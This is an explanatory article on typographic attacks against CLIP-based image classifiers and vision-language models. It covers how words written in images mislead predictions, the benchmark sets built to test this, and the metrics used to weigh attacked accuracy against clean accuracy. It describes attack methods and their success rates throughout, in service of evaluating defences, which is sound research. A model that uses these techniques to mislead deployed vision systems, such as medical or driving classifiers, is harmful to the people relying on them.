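# Evaluating the trade-off between robustness to text distractors and clean accuracy in image classifiers

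## Typographic attacks and the two accuracies a defence must report

A typographic attack puts misleading text into an image so that a model predicts what the text names instead of what the image shows. The attack works on image classifiers that use CLIP, a model OpenAI announced in early 2021. *Defense-Prefix for Preventing Typographic Attacks on CLIP* (Azuma and Matsui, 2023) gives the example of a photograph of a dog with a tag that reads "mouse", which CLIP classifies as a mouse. The word on the tag is a text distractor, meaning any misleading word or phrase in an image, whether or not someone put it there on purpose.

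Several groups have since proposed defences that reduce how much text in an image influences the model's prediction. Any of them may also make the model worse at recognising ordinary images. Judging a defence requires measuring both effects, and each is harder to measure than it looks.

### How CLIP classifies an image

CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder. Each turns its input into a vector, which is a list of numbers. Image and text vectors have the same length, so we can compare a picture with a sentence. The usual measure is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

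Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained the two encoders together on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet, in batches of 32,768 pairs. They used a "contrastive" training objective, which raised the similarity between each image and its own text and lowered the image's similarity to every other text in the batch. Each batch had 32,768 correct pairings and a little over a billion incorrect ones.

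The trained model can sort images into classes it was not trained on, which is called zero-shot classification. The user writes a short description of each class, such as "a photo of a dog". The text encoder turns each description into a vector, and the image encoder does the same for the picture. The predicted class is the one whose text vector is most similar to the image vector. Radford and colleagues used this method to match the ImageNet accuracy of ResNet-50, an older network, without using any of the 1.28 million labelled images on which ResNet-50 was trained.

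To get probabilities, one divides each similarity by a number called the temperature and applies the softmax function, which makes the results positive and makes them add up to one. With *x* for the image vector, *w*ᵢ for the text vector of class *i* and τ for the temperature, the probability of class *i* is

p(i | x) = exp(cos(wᵢ, x) / τ) / Σⱼ exp(cos(wⱼ, x) / τ)

where the sum runs over all the classes on the list. CLIP learns the temperature during training. Radford and colleagues started it at 0.07 and did not let it magnify the similarities by more than a factor of 100, which means that τ cannot fall below 0.01.

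An invented example with three classes and τ = 0.01 shows how little a tag has to do:

| Class description | Similarity, no tag | Probability, no tag | Similarity, "mouse" tag | Probability, "mouse" tag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a photo of a dog | 0.27 | 94.6% | 0.25 | 4.7% |
| a photo of a cat | 0.24 | 4.7% | 0.22 | 0.2% |
| a photo of a mouse | 0.22 | 0.6% | 0.28 | 95.0% |

The tag lowers the similarity with "dog" by 0.02 and raises the similarity with "mouse" by 0.06. Dividing by the temperature multiplies these small changes by 100 before the softmax, so the prediction switches from "dog" to "mouse", both with high confidence. At the starting temperature of 0.07, "dog" would get only 46.7% for the image without a tag. It would still be the top label, because dividing every similarity by the same positive number preserves their order. Accuracy depends only on the top label, so the temperature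 does not affect it.

The example also shows that an attack depends on the list of classes. If "mouse" is not on the list, the classifier cannot answer "mouse", although the tag may still push it towards another wrong class. Azuma and Matsui therefore include the words on the labels among the candidate classes when they test on photographs of labelled objects.

### Why a written word moves the image vector

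CLIP was trained to match images with captions from the internet, with no separate training in reading. A photograph of a shop front with "bakery" over the door may well have a caption containing the word "bakery", so an image encoder that picks up the letters will match such pictures to their captions more often than one that detects only bricks and glass. The training objective does not treat a word on an object as less important than the object. Radford and colleagues count the recognition of text in images among the tasks that CLIP learned in this way, and *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) traces both object recognition and reading to the same contrastive objective. If that is right, removing CLIP's ability to read would probably affect its object recognition at least slightly.

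In *Dyslexify*, Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) measured how easily the written word can be extracted from CLIP's internal vectors. They overlaid images from 100 ImageNet classes with the name of a wrong class, then trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers that take a model's internal vector as input, to predict either the object or the written class. At the final layer, the probe for the written class was right more than 99% of the time in every CLIP model they tested, from small to very large. Information about the object built up gradually from layer to layer, while information about the word appeared rather suddenly in the second half of the network. The probes show only that the information is present and easy to extract, but CLIP's errors on images with misleading text show that its classifications depend on it.

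*Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah et al., 2021) gave the first systematic account of those errors in March 2021, two months after the announcement of CLIP. Alec Radford, first author on the CLIP paper, had noticed that the model was learning to read and suggested text attacks as a line of research. Goh, Olah and colleagues studied individual neurons, units that each output a single number, in the last layers of the image encoder. Some neurons responded to a subject in whatever form it appeared. For example, one responded to photographs of spiders, to the comic-book hero Spider-Man and to an image of the word "spider".

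An attacker can exploit such a neuron. OpenAI describes a "finance" neuron that responds to both piggy banks and rows of dollar signs. Writing enough dollar signs over a picture of a dog made the model classify it as a piggy bank. OpenAI also found that handwritten labels on household objects often changed the classification, so the attack needs only pen and paper.

To get beyond anecdotes, Goh and colleagues automated the attack. They overlaid a short text eight times on each of 1,000 ImageNet validation images, always at the same eight positions and in the same style of lettering. An attack succeeded if the target class became the model's top prediction, and they did not count images that the model had already assigned to that class. Before any text went on, the classifier was right on 74.2% of the images. Some of the results:

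| Text in the image | Target class | Pixels changed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| trash | waste container | 7.59% | 95.4% |
| shark | great white shark | 8.33% | 62.2% |
| meow | Siamese cat | 8.44% | 46.5% |
| three dollar signs | piggy bank | 6.99% | 36.4% |

The best attacks reportedly had a success rate of 97%. In one example, the model's top label for an image of a chihuahua was "chihuahua", with a probability of only 17.5%. Adding the word "pizza" to the image lowered that to 1.5% and raised the probability of "pizza" to 83.7%.

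These rates established the weakness, but they do not estimate how often a stray word fools CLIP. The group had searched for texts that work, partly by inspecting neurons and partly by trying short class names one after another, and it used eight copies of a word, which is much more text than one tag. The rates are also for a linear probe on CLIP's image encoder, not for zero-shot classification. Nor does a success rate give the accuracy under attack, because if 36.4% of the images are classified as piggy banks, the other 63.6% may be classified correctly or wrong in some other way.

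Later authors mostly report accuracy. Azuma and Matsui found that adding a single wrong class name to each image lowered one CLIP model's average zero-shot accuracy over ten datasets from 61.55% to 34.59%. The drop varied across datasets, with accuracy falling by 28 points on a dataset of pet breeds (from 87.35% to 58.95%) and by almost 38 points on a dataset of car models (from 58.72% to 21.02%).

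### Two accuracies and two differences

Measuring how little text changes a classifier's answers is not enough to judge a defence, because a useless classifier can resist text perfectly. For example, a classifier that ignores the picture and always answers "dog" will give the same answer whatever word is on a tag. On a test with 100 equally common classes, it is right 1% of the time with or without text, so its accuracy does not fall under attack.

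Accuracy on attacked images reveals this extreme case, since the classifier gets 1% there too, but it does not reveal milder versions. Suppose two defended models each classify 65% of attacked images correctly, and one reaches 78% on ordinary images while the other reaches 66%. The models look equal if only attacked images are tested. The second has almost closed the gap between attacked and ordinary images, but largely by getting worse at the ordinary ones.

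So a defence needs at least two accuracies, each measured before and after. *Clean accuracy* is the share of ordinary, unattacked images that the model classifies correctly. *Attacked accuracy* is the share of images with a text distractor for which the model predicts the pictured object; some papers call it object classification accuracy, or OCA. Two differences follow:

clean cost = clean accuracy of the undefended model − clean accuracy of the defended model

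robustness gain = attacked accuracy of the defended model − attacked accuracy of the undefended model

The changes in clean accuracy and in accuracy under attack are both given in percentage points. As an invented example, suppose a model is tested on 1,000 ordinary photographs and on the same 1,000 with a wrong word added to each. Without the defence, it classifies 800 of the ordinary photographs and 450 of the attacked ones correctly. With the defence, it classifies 780 and 650 correctly, so clean accuracy falls by 2 points and accuracy under attack rises by 20.

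| | Undefended | Defended | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 80.0% | 78.0% | clean cost: 2.0 points |
| Attacked accuracy | 45.0% | 65.0% | robustness gain: 20.0 points |

It is safer to report improvements in percentage points than as relative figures, and to give the four accuracies themselves. The change from 450 to 650 is a relative improvement of 44%, which sounds more impressive than 20 points, but relative figures depend heavily on where the undefended model started. A "20% improvement" is also ambiguous, since it may mean either 20 points or a fifth of the starting value. With all four accuracies, readers can also see that the defended model in the example still loses 13 points when a word appears in the picture, which they could not work out from the two differences alone.

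By convention, a loss of clean accuracy is written as a positive number, so a negative number means that the defended model does better on ordinary images. Azuma and Matsui's defence, for example, raised clean accuracy on ImageNet from 62.02% to 62.48%, although it lowered average clean accuracy over their ten datasets.

In *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization*, Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026) write both demands into the definition of the problem. They look for the smallest set of components inside CLIP that they can alter while keeping the expected error below one limit on attacked images and below another on clean images. This states the aim clearly but leaves open where the limits should lie. Designers who tolerate a one-point drop in clean accuracy will end up with different defences from those who tolerate five.

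How much clean accuracy to give up for robustness depends on how often misleading text appears in the images a system receives. If such text is rare, a loss of 2 points on all other images can outweigh a gain of 20 points on attacked ones.

### Who needs the answer

The problem most directly affects people who run CLIP as a zero-shot classifier. Hufe and colleagues list healthcare, remote sensing and content moderation among the fields that use CLIP models. They tested a model for classifying skin lesions and found that added text lowered its accuracy at detecting melanoma by up to 22%. The text can make the model classify a malignant lesion as benign. Photographs of skin seldom need reading, so a clinic could use a defended model that has lost the ability to read, provided it still recognises lesions. A content moderator may need that ability, because the offensive part of an image may be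 the words in it.

Systems built around CLIP can inherit the weakness. Azuma and Matsui added wrong words to objects in COCO, a standard detection dataset, and tested RegionCLIP, a detector whose image encoder comes from CLIP. Even when they supplied the correct bounding boxes, its score fell from 65.5 to 25.0 out of 100. *Not What You Asked For* (2026) extends the attack to household robots, using printed stickers on physical objects.

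Large vision-language models, which process images with a vision encoder and answer in text, are probably the largest group of indirect users. LLaVA, Qwen-VL and InternVL have all used CLIP encoders. Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues (2025) found in *SCAM* that models of the LLaVA family are also vulnerable to typographic attacks, and they link this to weaknesses in the models' encoders. People ask these models to read signs, forms and screenshots, so a defence that preserves object recognition but removes the ability to read may still be a poor choice for them.

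## Test images with misleading text

A model's accuracy under attack depends on the attacked images as well as on the model. The easiest way to make these images is to print words over photographs that already have labels. Some researchers instead photograph real objects with handwritten notes on them, and one group has used an image-editing model to add signs and watermarks to existing scenes. The method affects how natural the text looks and whether researchers can check what the model would have answered without it.

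### Words printed over existing photographs

For each image in a labelled dataset, a program picks a wrong class at random from the dataset's list of classes and prints its name at a random position on the image. The original label is still the correct answer, and the wrong word is always one of the classifier's possible answers. The unmodified image serves as the clean version.

Azuma and Matsui made ten attacked test sets in this way, from ImageNet, a second set of general objects, and eight sets of pets, cars, flowers, food, aircraft, textures, scenes and satellite images. They took the recipe from Ilharco, Wortsman and colleagues (2022), in *Patching open-vocabulary models by interpolating weights*, who used printed words to train a defence called PAINT. Hufe and colleagues followed a similar procedure for ImageNet-100-Typo, which uses a 100-class subset of ImageNet, but they describe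 it in less detail:

| | Ten sets of Azuma and Matsui | ImageNet-100-Typo |
|---|---|---|
| Fonts | Roman, Courier, Times | Times New Roman, Georgia, Arial |
| Size | 20 to 40 points | not stated |
| Colour | one of eight, with a 1-point outline in another colour | not stated |
| Position | random, with whole words visible | random |
| Cropping | shorter side resized to 224 pixels, then the central 224 × 224 square | not stated |

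If one point equals one pixel, as is common in image software, 20- to 40-point letters take up roughly 9% to 18% of the height of a 224-pixel image. Larger text generally causes more misclassifications, so two overlay sets can differ in difficulty because of font size alone.

The method is easy to adapt to other tasks. For object detection, Azuma and Matsui printed a word inside each object's bounding box and kept it to less than 0.8 times the box's width. In the skin-lesion tests by Hufe and colleagues, the wrong word was always the opposite diagnosis when the only classes were "benign" and "malignant".

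Azuma and Matsui found that overlaying misleading text on images from EuroSAT, a set of satellite photographs with ten classes, cut CLIP's accuracy from 42.98% to 4.86%. Random guessing would give about 10%, so the text must have steered the model towards wrong answers, not just made the pictures harder to recognise.

On other datasets it is less clear how much of the damage comes from the meaning of the word. In *Disentangling visual and written concepts in CLIP*, Materzyńska, Torralba and Bau (2022) printed random letters or words from a list of over 200,000 English words on ImageNet photographs, so the text would seldom name an ImageNet class. The accuracy of ViT-B/32, a small CLIP model, fell almost 24 points, from 56.72% to 33.04%. When Azuma and Matsui used wrong class names on ImageNet, the same model's accuracy fell almost 23 points, from 62.02% to 39.10%. The experiments used different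 class descriptions and perhaps different lettering, so the comparison is not controlled. Still, it suggests that a good part of the loss might occur with any text, either because the letters cover the object or because they shift the image vector in an irrelevant direction. A controlled test would require printing class names and nonsense strings in the same style on the same images.

Another weakness is that overlays look alike. Hufe and colleagues trained a simple classifier on CLIP's internal vectors to tell ImageNet-100 images from their ImageNet-100-Typo versions. It separated the two perfectly but also classed many ordinary photographs containing real writing as text-free, which means it had learned to recognise the style of the overlay. A defence trained on overlays could fail in the same way. Azuma and Matsui trained their own defence and PAINT on overlays in the style of the test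 sets, and PAINT did better than their defence on overlays but worse on photographs of real notes.

Some of the ordinary images also contain text. Hufe and colleagues examined one attention head, a component that selects which parts of the image to copy information from, and found that it drew much more on the image for some ordinary ImageNet-100 photographs than for others. Among the photographs in the high group, they found watermarks and copyright tags. "Clean" accuracy on ImageNet-100 is therefore accuracy without *added* text, and some of the images may already contain writing that mildly distracts the model or helps it.

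### Handwritten notes on real objects

Photographs of text on paper avoid the artificial look of an overlay, because the writing bends with the paper, catches the light and gets smaller as the camera moves away. But somebody has to arrange and photograph each scene, so these test sets contain far fewer images than overlay sets.

Materzyńska and colleagues collected 180 images of 20 objects (later papers report 171 images in 19 categories), using eight attack words handwritten on sticky notes. With so few words, a single word that affects CLIP unusually strongly can noticeably shift the overall result.

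Ilharco and colleagues tested PAINT on a more varied but smaller set of photographs, which later authors call the PAINT set. Its 110 images show everyday objects with sticky notes, covering 89 objects and 87 attack words, so most objects appear only once. The researchers wanted to check whether training on printed words helps against real ones, and it raised their model's accuracy on these photographs by 41 percentage points.

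RTA-100 is the largest of the three, with 1,000 photographs in 100 categories. Azuma and Matsui wrote the name of one object on a tag, put the tag on a different object and photographed it with an iPhone X from 10 centimetres to 2 metres away, keeping the whole word visible. For example, one frisbee is tagged "pen". Before taking the pictures, they chose at random among three lettering styles (normal, bold and italic), four tag colours and four pen colours. This makes it unlikely that, say, all the frisbees have blue tags, which would make it hard to separate the effect of the colour from that of the object.

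Later papers describe RTA-100 differently. Hufe and colleagues write that the notes were "overlaid onto natural images", which suggests digital editing. Liu and colleagues call it a mixture of synthetic and real attacks drawn from ten regular datasets, two typographic datasets and the literature. Their description resembles the whole collection that Azuma and Matsui used to test their defence, which included ten ordinary datasets and the two older sets of photographs. The original account is the most reliable, since it comes from the people who took the pictures.

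Azuma and Matsui count the words on the tags among the candidate classes, so the number of candidates differs between test sets. RTA-100 has 100, since its words are also names of objects in the set. The PAINT set could have as many as 176, if no word is also the name of an object. Accuracies on different sets are not directly comparable, because more candidates give the model more wrong classes to choose from.

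A more serious problem is that these sets lack photographs of the same scenes without the writing. CLIP classified 47.20% of the RTA-100 images correctly in Azuma and Matsui's test. It might have misclassified some of the rest even without the writing, because the object was small, partly hidden or of a kind that CLIP seldom recognises. A second dataset of ordinary photographs cannot show how many, because its objects and conditions are different.

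### Signs drawn by an image-editing model

Liu and colleagues tried to combine the scale of overlays with more natural text. For IN-100-Text they took the 5,000 validation images of a 100-class subset of ImageNet and had Qwen-Image-Edit, a model that changes pictures according to written instructions, add a wrong class name to each one. The text appears in one of seven forms:

- a neon sign
- a comic speech balloon
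- a street sign
- a billboard
- an engraved metal plate
- sculpted three-dimensional lettering
- an obvious watermark

The instruction named the object's true class and specified that the sign go "next to" the object, so the text should not usually cover it. This also introduces forms of writing other than sticky notes and printed overlays, such as billboards, which a street camera is more likely to capture than a sticky note on an object.

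The editing can change more than the text, though. Liu and colleagues counted a pixel as edited if any of its three colour channels differed by more than 20 on a scale of 255. The edits covered 16.3% of the image on average, with a median of 11.5%, because some images were edited far more than most. The eight copies of a word in Goh and colleagues' attacks changed about 7% to 8% of the pixels. Some of the extra area is expected, since a street sign needs a board and a pole, but it is unclear from the percentages whether the model changed anything else. It may also have redrawn the background or part of the object, and since it was given the true class, it could have made the object easier to recognise.

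When an image editor adds a misleading word to a photograph, the original can serve as the clean image for comparison. However, any difference in a classifier's accuracy between the two versions reflects both the word and everything else the editor changed. A copy of the photograph with a blank sign added would make a better comparison, although two runs of the editor might not change the scene in the same way.

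A smaller uncertainty is whether the edited and clean images cover the same classes. Liu and colleagues cite different sources for the ImageNet subset behind IN-100-Text and the ImageNet-100 on which they report clean accuracy. If the classes differ, subtracting one accuracy from the other does not give the effect of the editing.

### The same scene with and without the word

A matched clean set contains the same scenes as the attacked set, without the distractor text. It is needed because accuracy on the attacked set alone doesn't show whether errors come from the text or from the difficulty of the scenes. Suppose a model classifies 60 of 100 attacked photographs correctly. If it classifies 95 of the same scenes correctly without the text, the text lowers its accuracy by 35 points. If it classifies only 65 correctly, the text lowers its accuracy by 5 points, and most of the errors occur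 because the scenes are hard to classify.

Pairing also lets evaluators examine individual images. If a model classifies an image correctly without the word and incorrectly with it, and nothing else in the image has changed, the word caused the error.

The largest set of photographs with this design comes from *SCAM*. Nine contributors, each with a different smartphone, photographed objects in homes, shops and streets with an unrelated English word or phrase handwritten on a sticky note next to the object. There are 1,162 images with 660 objects and 206 attack words, in 1,147 different combinations. The words include everyday terms and some that matter for driving, such as "pedestrian" and "no left turn". Westerhoff and colleagues then made two edited versions of each photograph:

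- **NoSCAM** hides the writing by painting over the note in its own colour.
- **SynthSCAM** puts the same word back digitally, in the font Roboto and the colour of the original ink.

NoSCAM keeps the blank note in the picture, so the note covers the same part of the scene in all three versions. The difference in accuracy between NoSCAM and SCAM therefore comes almost entirely from the writing, though painting over the writing may have left traces that also affect the result.

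For each image, the CLIP-type models chose between two labels, the object and the attack word. Westerhoff and colleagues averaged the text vectors of 32 descriptions for each label and picked the label whose average was closer to the image's vector. They gave large vision-language models a multiple-choice question with the same two options in random order.

The group tested 99 CLIP-type models and 12 large vision-language models. On average, handwritten words lowered the accuracy of the CLIP-type models by about 26 points. The differences between families are large, as a selection of the results shows (accuracy in %, drop in points):

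| Model | NoSCAM | SCAM | Drop on SCAM | SynthSCAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ResNet-50, OpenAI | 97.76 | 36.61 | 61.15 | 22.39 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14, OpenAI | 99.14 | 40.14 | 59.00 | 26.61 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16, LAION-2B data | 98.71 | 69.16 | 29.55 | 52.28 |
| CLIP ViT-bigG/14, LAION-2B data | 99.40 | 70.89 | 28.51 | 58.91 |
| SigLIP ViT-B/16 | 99.22 | 81.40 | 17.82 | 75.45 |
| LLaVA 1.6, 7B | 97.50 | 58.43 | 39.07 | 61.45 |
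| LLaVA 1.6, 34B | 98.97 | 84.85 | 14.11 | 85.11 |
| Gemma 3, 27B | 97.42 | 81.67 | 15.75 | 83.65 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 99.31 | 91.13 | 8.18 | 90.28 |
| GPT-4o | 99.48 | 96.82 | 2.67 | 94.58 |

OpenAI's original CLIP models did much worse than later models of the same type at every size. SigLIP, a related model with a different training objective, did better than CLIP on average. The number of parameters made no noticeable difference among the CLIP-type models, but the training data did. Ten versions of ViT-B/16 that differed only in their training data ranged from 68.39% to 91.82% on SCAM. One version, trained on image-text pairs that OpenAI's CLIP had rated as good matches, reached 71.15%, compared with 88.72% for a version trained on the unfiltered pool. A plausible explanation is that CLIP gives high ratings to pictures that contain the words of their own captions, so the filtered data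 has more of these pictures and models trained on it learn the same weakness.

In large vision-language models, the language component also affects robustness to misleading text. All the LLaVA models in the study use the same OpenAI image encoder, which on its own classified only 33.85% of the SCAM images correctly. With that encoder, the 7B version of LLaVA reached 58.43% and the 34B version 84.85%. In a preliminary experiment, Westerhoff and colleagues gave LLaVA a more robust image encoder, but LLaVA did not become clearly more robust, and its overall performance fell. The models date from 2025 or earlier and were tested with only English words and one simple style of question, so the figures may not apply to newer systems.

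Average accuracy also fell as the note took up more of the picture, so the 26-point drop depends on how close the contributors stood and how large they wrote.

Because the model chooses between two labels, SCAM isolates whether the object or the word has more influence on the answer. OpenAI's ViT-L/14 scored 40.14%, below the 50% expected from guessing, so it followed the word more often than the object. But the test is of little use for measuring how much a defence reduces accuracy on ordinary images. Nearly every model in the table scores 97% to 99% on NoSCAM, because telling a clock from a taxi is easy. A defence could make a model much worse at telling a clock from a watch without lowering its NoSCAM accuracy.

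### Whether printed words predict the effect of handwriting

If printed text fooled models on the same images as handwriting, researchers could skip most of the photography. Westerhoff and colleagues conclude that the two are closely aligned. They counted how often each kind of attack succeeded on each scene, and averaged the counts over all CLIP-type models with more than 90% accuracy on NoSCAM:

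| | Printed word fails | Printed word succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten word fails | 648 | 154 |
| Handwritten word succeeds | 18 | 341 |

The two attacks had the same outcome on 989 of 1,161 images, or 85% (percentages here are calculated from rounded averages). When handwriting fooled a model, the printed word in the same place also fooled it 95% of the time. Handwriting worked in only 69% of the cases where the printed word did. Printed words were the stronger attack, perhaps because Roboto is easier to read than handwriting. They lowered accuracy by an average of 36 points across all 99 models, 10 more than handwriting did. Tests with synthetic text are therefore a good way to identify vulnerable scenes, but they overestimate how much accuracy CLIP would lose to a handwritten note.

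The agreement was somewhat lower for large vision-language models, at 81%. Printed and handwritten words were about equally strong attacks overall, but printed words succeeded on only 62% of the images where handwriting succeeded.

This evidence only partly supports the use of overlays. SynthSCAM keeps the real note, its position and the colour of the ink, and changes only the lettering. The overlays in Azuma and Matsui's ten sets have random colours and positions and no paper behind them, and Westerhoff and colleagues did not test whether results on those overlays predict results on handwriting. The models they tested were also undefended. Defended models are the ones whose robustness is in question, and they may have learned to ignore one style of lettering better than another. If so, their accuracy on printed words could fail to predict their accuracy on handwriting.

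A rougher check is whether different test sets rank the same models in the same order. Three groups have published results for what appear to be the same five undefended CLIP models. The SCAM figures come from Westerhoff and colleagues, those for ImageNet-100-Typo from Hufe and colleagues, and the rest from Liu and colleagues. The last column is accuracy on ordinary ImageNet-100 images minus accuracy on ImageNet-100-Typo, in percentage points. All other figures are accuracies in percent.

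| Model | SCAM | RTA-100 | Materzyńska set | PAINT set | IN-100-Text | ImageNet-100-Typo | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 69.2 | 56.3 | 52.2 | 60.2 | 54.6 | 46.9 | 27.4 |
| ViT-L/14 | 62.5 | 54.6 | 51.7 | 61.2 | 58.2 | 51.9 | 27.9 |
| ViT-H/14 | 63.0 | 53.4 | 46.1 | 49.5 | 56.6 | 54.1 | 29.7 |
| ViT-g/14 | 61.9 | 50.3 | 58.3 | 53.4 | 57.0 | 46.7 | 36.5 |
| ViT-bigG/14 | 70.9 | 61.0 | 48.3 | 49.5 | 62.3 | 61.9 | 23.2 |

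The models rank in almost the same order on the two large sets of photographs, SCAM and RTA-100, with ViT-bigG/14 first and ViT-g/14 last. The rankings on the two small sets differ from this order and from each other. ViT-g/14 ranks first on the Materzyńska set, and ViT-bigG/14 ties for last on the PAINT set. These differences may well be due to chance, since both sets have so few images.

ViT-B/16 has the second-smallest drop in accuracy from ordinary ImageNet-100 images to ImageNet-100-Typo, almost the same as ViT-L/14's, and ranking the five models by this drop gives the same order as on RTA-100. ViT-B/16 looks more vulnerable when judged only by its accuracy on ImageNet-100-Typo, where only ViT-g/14 scores lower, but it also has the lowest accuracy on ordinary ImageNet-100 images, at 74.4% compared with 79.8% to 85.1% for the others.

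## Metrics for confusion with the written label

Accuracy under attack counts all wrong answers the same way. If a dog wears a tag that reads "mouse", the answers "mouse" and "wolf" are both errors. The tag almost certainly caused the answer "mouse", but the classifier might have answered "wolf" even without the tag. A defence against misleading text can only fix mistakes that the text causes, so it helps to count those separately from other mistakes.

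### Three possible outcomes

On an attacked image, a classifier names either the pictured object, the class written in the image, or some third class. For a test with N attacked images:

attacked accuracy (OCA) = images assigned to the pictured object / N

text confusion rate (TCR) = images assigned to the written class / N

other-error rate = images assigned to a third class / N

The distractor never names the pictured object, so no image counts twice and the three shares add up to 100%. Anyone who knows two of them can work out the third:

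other-error rate = 100% − OCA − TCR

Liu and colleagues give OCA and TCR for five CLIP models, with and without a defence that switches off selected attention heads. The table shows their results on RTA-100, the set of 1,000 photographs of objects with wrong names on tags. All values are percentages, and the last column is calculated from the other two.

| Model | OCA, undefended → defended | TCR, undefended → defended | Other errors, undefended → defended |
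|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 56.3 → 68.7 | 30.8 → 12.6 | 12.9 → 18.7 |
| ViT-L/14 | 54.6 → 68.9 | 39.0 → 21.2 | 6.4 → 9.9 |
| ViT-H/14 | 53.4 → 76.2 | 42.0 → 14.4 | 4.6 → 9.4 |
| ViT-g/14 | 50.3 → 68.8 | 45.8 → 23.4 | 3.9 → 7.8 |
| ViT-bigG/14 | 61.0 → 75.7 | 32.5 → 15.3 | 6.5 → 9.0 |

For ViT-B/16, confusion with the written word fell by 18.2 points, but accuracy rose by only 12.4. Predictions of classes that were neither the object nor the written word rose by the remaining 5.8 points. These are net changes, so the defence may also have turned some correct answers into wrong ones. Only results for individual images would show how many.

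The table also shows that models with similar attacked accuracy can make errors for different reasons. With the defence, ViT-B/16, ViT-L/14 and ViT-g/14 all score between 68.7% and 68.9%, but the written word accounts for about 40% of the remaining errors of ViT-B/16 and 75% of those of ViT-g/14. A defence that fixed only these errors could raise accuracy by at most 12.6 points for ViT-B/16 and 23.4 points for ViT-g/14. Improving ViT-B/16 would mostly require better object recognition.

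Text can also cause errors in which the model chooses a class other than the written one. Wang, Zhao and Larson (2025), in *Typographic Attacks in a Multi-Image Setting*, found a "non-negligible" number of these errors when they tested a CLIP model only on images that it had classified correctly without text. TCR is therefore closer to a lower bound on the harm done by text than to a full count.

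The share of images for which a model predicts the written class can slightly overstate the harm, because a model that ignores text will sometimes predict that class by accident. This is rare with 100 classes and a randomly chosen distractor. A model that misclassifies 25% of images and spreads its errors evenly over the 99 wrong classes would predict the written one about 0.25% of the time. The accidental rate is higher with fewer classes, or with distractors that resemble the object. Testing the model on the same scenes without text measures this rate directly.

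Liu and colleagues formally define CLIP's vulnerability as predicting the text much more often than the object. Comparing the two rates, however, shows that their own undefended models predicted the object more often in 18 of 20 combinations of model and test set. The exceptions were ViT-H/14 and ViT-bigG/14 on Materzyńska and colleagues' photographs, where the models predicted the text more often by a small margin (53.3% to 46.1% for ViT-H/14). Misleading text still causes a large share of these models' errors.

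### Why other errors rise under a defence

With the defence, all five models more often mistook objects in RTA-100 for something other than the written word. This may be harmless, because some objects are hard to recognise even without a tag, and a model that is no longer misled by the word can still get them wrong. But the defence may also have removed information that the model needs to recognise objects, which would be more worrying.

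A matched clean set would help to tell these apart, but RTA-100 does not have one. IN-100-Text, a set of ImageNet photographs to which an image editor added signs and watermarks, allows a rough check. If the images on which the model stops naming the written word are about as hard as ordinary ones, the model should classify them correctly about as often as it does ordinary images. In the table below, the fourth column gives the gain in accuracy divided by the fall in TCR (own calculation), and the last gives the undefended model's accuracy on ordinary ImageNet-100 images.

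| Model | Fall in TCR (points) | Gain in OCA (points) | Gain as a share of the fall | Undefended clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 25.9 | 19.6 | 76% | 74.8% |
| ViT-L/14 | 20.8 | 16.7 | 80% | 80.0% |
| ViT-H/14 | 27.4 | 22.5 | 82% | 83.8% |
| ViT-g/14 | 23.7 | 19.4 | 82% | 83.8% |
| ViT-bigG/14 | 22.1 | 18.3 | 83% | 85.3% |

The last two columns differ by less than 3 points for every model, which supports the harmless explanation. The evidence is indirect, because the changes are net and the editing may have made the images easier or harder to classify. On RTA-100, the corresponding share is between 80% and 85% for four of the models but only 68% for ViT-B/16. That model had by far the most other errors on RTA-100 before the defence, so it may be worse at recognising those objects.

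A low TCR is not a good goal in itself, because a model can avoid the written word by giving some other wrong answer. Liu and colleagues varied the number of attention heads that their defence switches off in ViT-H/14 and tested each version on RTA-100:

| Heads switched off | OCA | TCR | Other errors (calculated) | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 66.5% | 27.1% | 6.4% | 83.9% |
| 15 | 76.3% | 15.4% | 8.3% | 83.3% |
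| 24 | 75.9% | 14.0% | 10.1% | 83.2% |

Going from 15 to 24 heads lowered TCR by 1.4 points, but accuracy also fell slightly. The difference is only about four photographs, so the two versions are practically tied on accuracy. Someone who looked only at TCR would choose 24 heads and gain no accuracy.

### The share of the damage recovered

A robustness gain of 20 points is impressive if the attack cost 22 points and less so if it cost 50. Dividing the gain by the damage puts the two cases on the same scale:

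share of damage recovered = robustness gain / (undefended clean accuracy − undefended attacked accuracy)

The share of lost accuracy that a defence recovers is 0% if the defence does not help and 100% if the defended model does as well on attacked images as the undefended model does on clean ones. On IN-100-Text, the defence of Liu and colleagues raised the accuracy of ViT-B/16 from 54.6% to 74.2%. The undefended model scores 74.8% on ordinary ImageNet-100 images, so the attack lowered its accuracy by 20.2 points and the defence recovered 19.6 of them, or about 97%. The same calculation gives 83% for ViT-H/14, 80% for ViT-bigG/14, 77% for ViT-L/14 and 72% for ViT-g/14. ViT-H/14 gained the most points from the defence, but it had also lost the most to the attack.

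The 97% recovery figure is uncertain because 74.8% is only an estimate of ViT-B/16's accuracy on the edited scenes without the text. The editor may have changed more than the text, and the two sets of images may cover different classes. The defence would have recovered 88% of the lost accuracy if the true accuracy without the text were 2 points higher, and 108% if it were 2 points lower.

Text can also still affect a classifier whose accuracy does not drop. The defended ViT-B/16 scores 74.2% on both the ordinary and the edited images, but it names the written class on 7.1% of the edited images, far more than the roughly 0.3% expected by chance. Perhaps it would have misclassified most of these images anyway. Or the other edited images may be slightly easier than the originals, which would hide some of the remaining damage. Comparing the model's answers on each pair of images would distinguish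 between these explanations.

Printed overlays avoid the problem because the clean images show the same scenes. Printed words lowered CLIP's accuracy by an average of 27.0 points over Azuma and Matsui's ten datasets, and their defence regained 9.6 of those points, or 36%. The share varies a lot between datasets. It is 63% for Caltech101, a set of general objects, but only 20% for the dataset of car models, where the attack lowered accuracy more and the defence regained fewer points.

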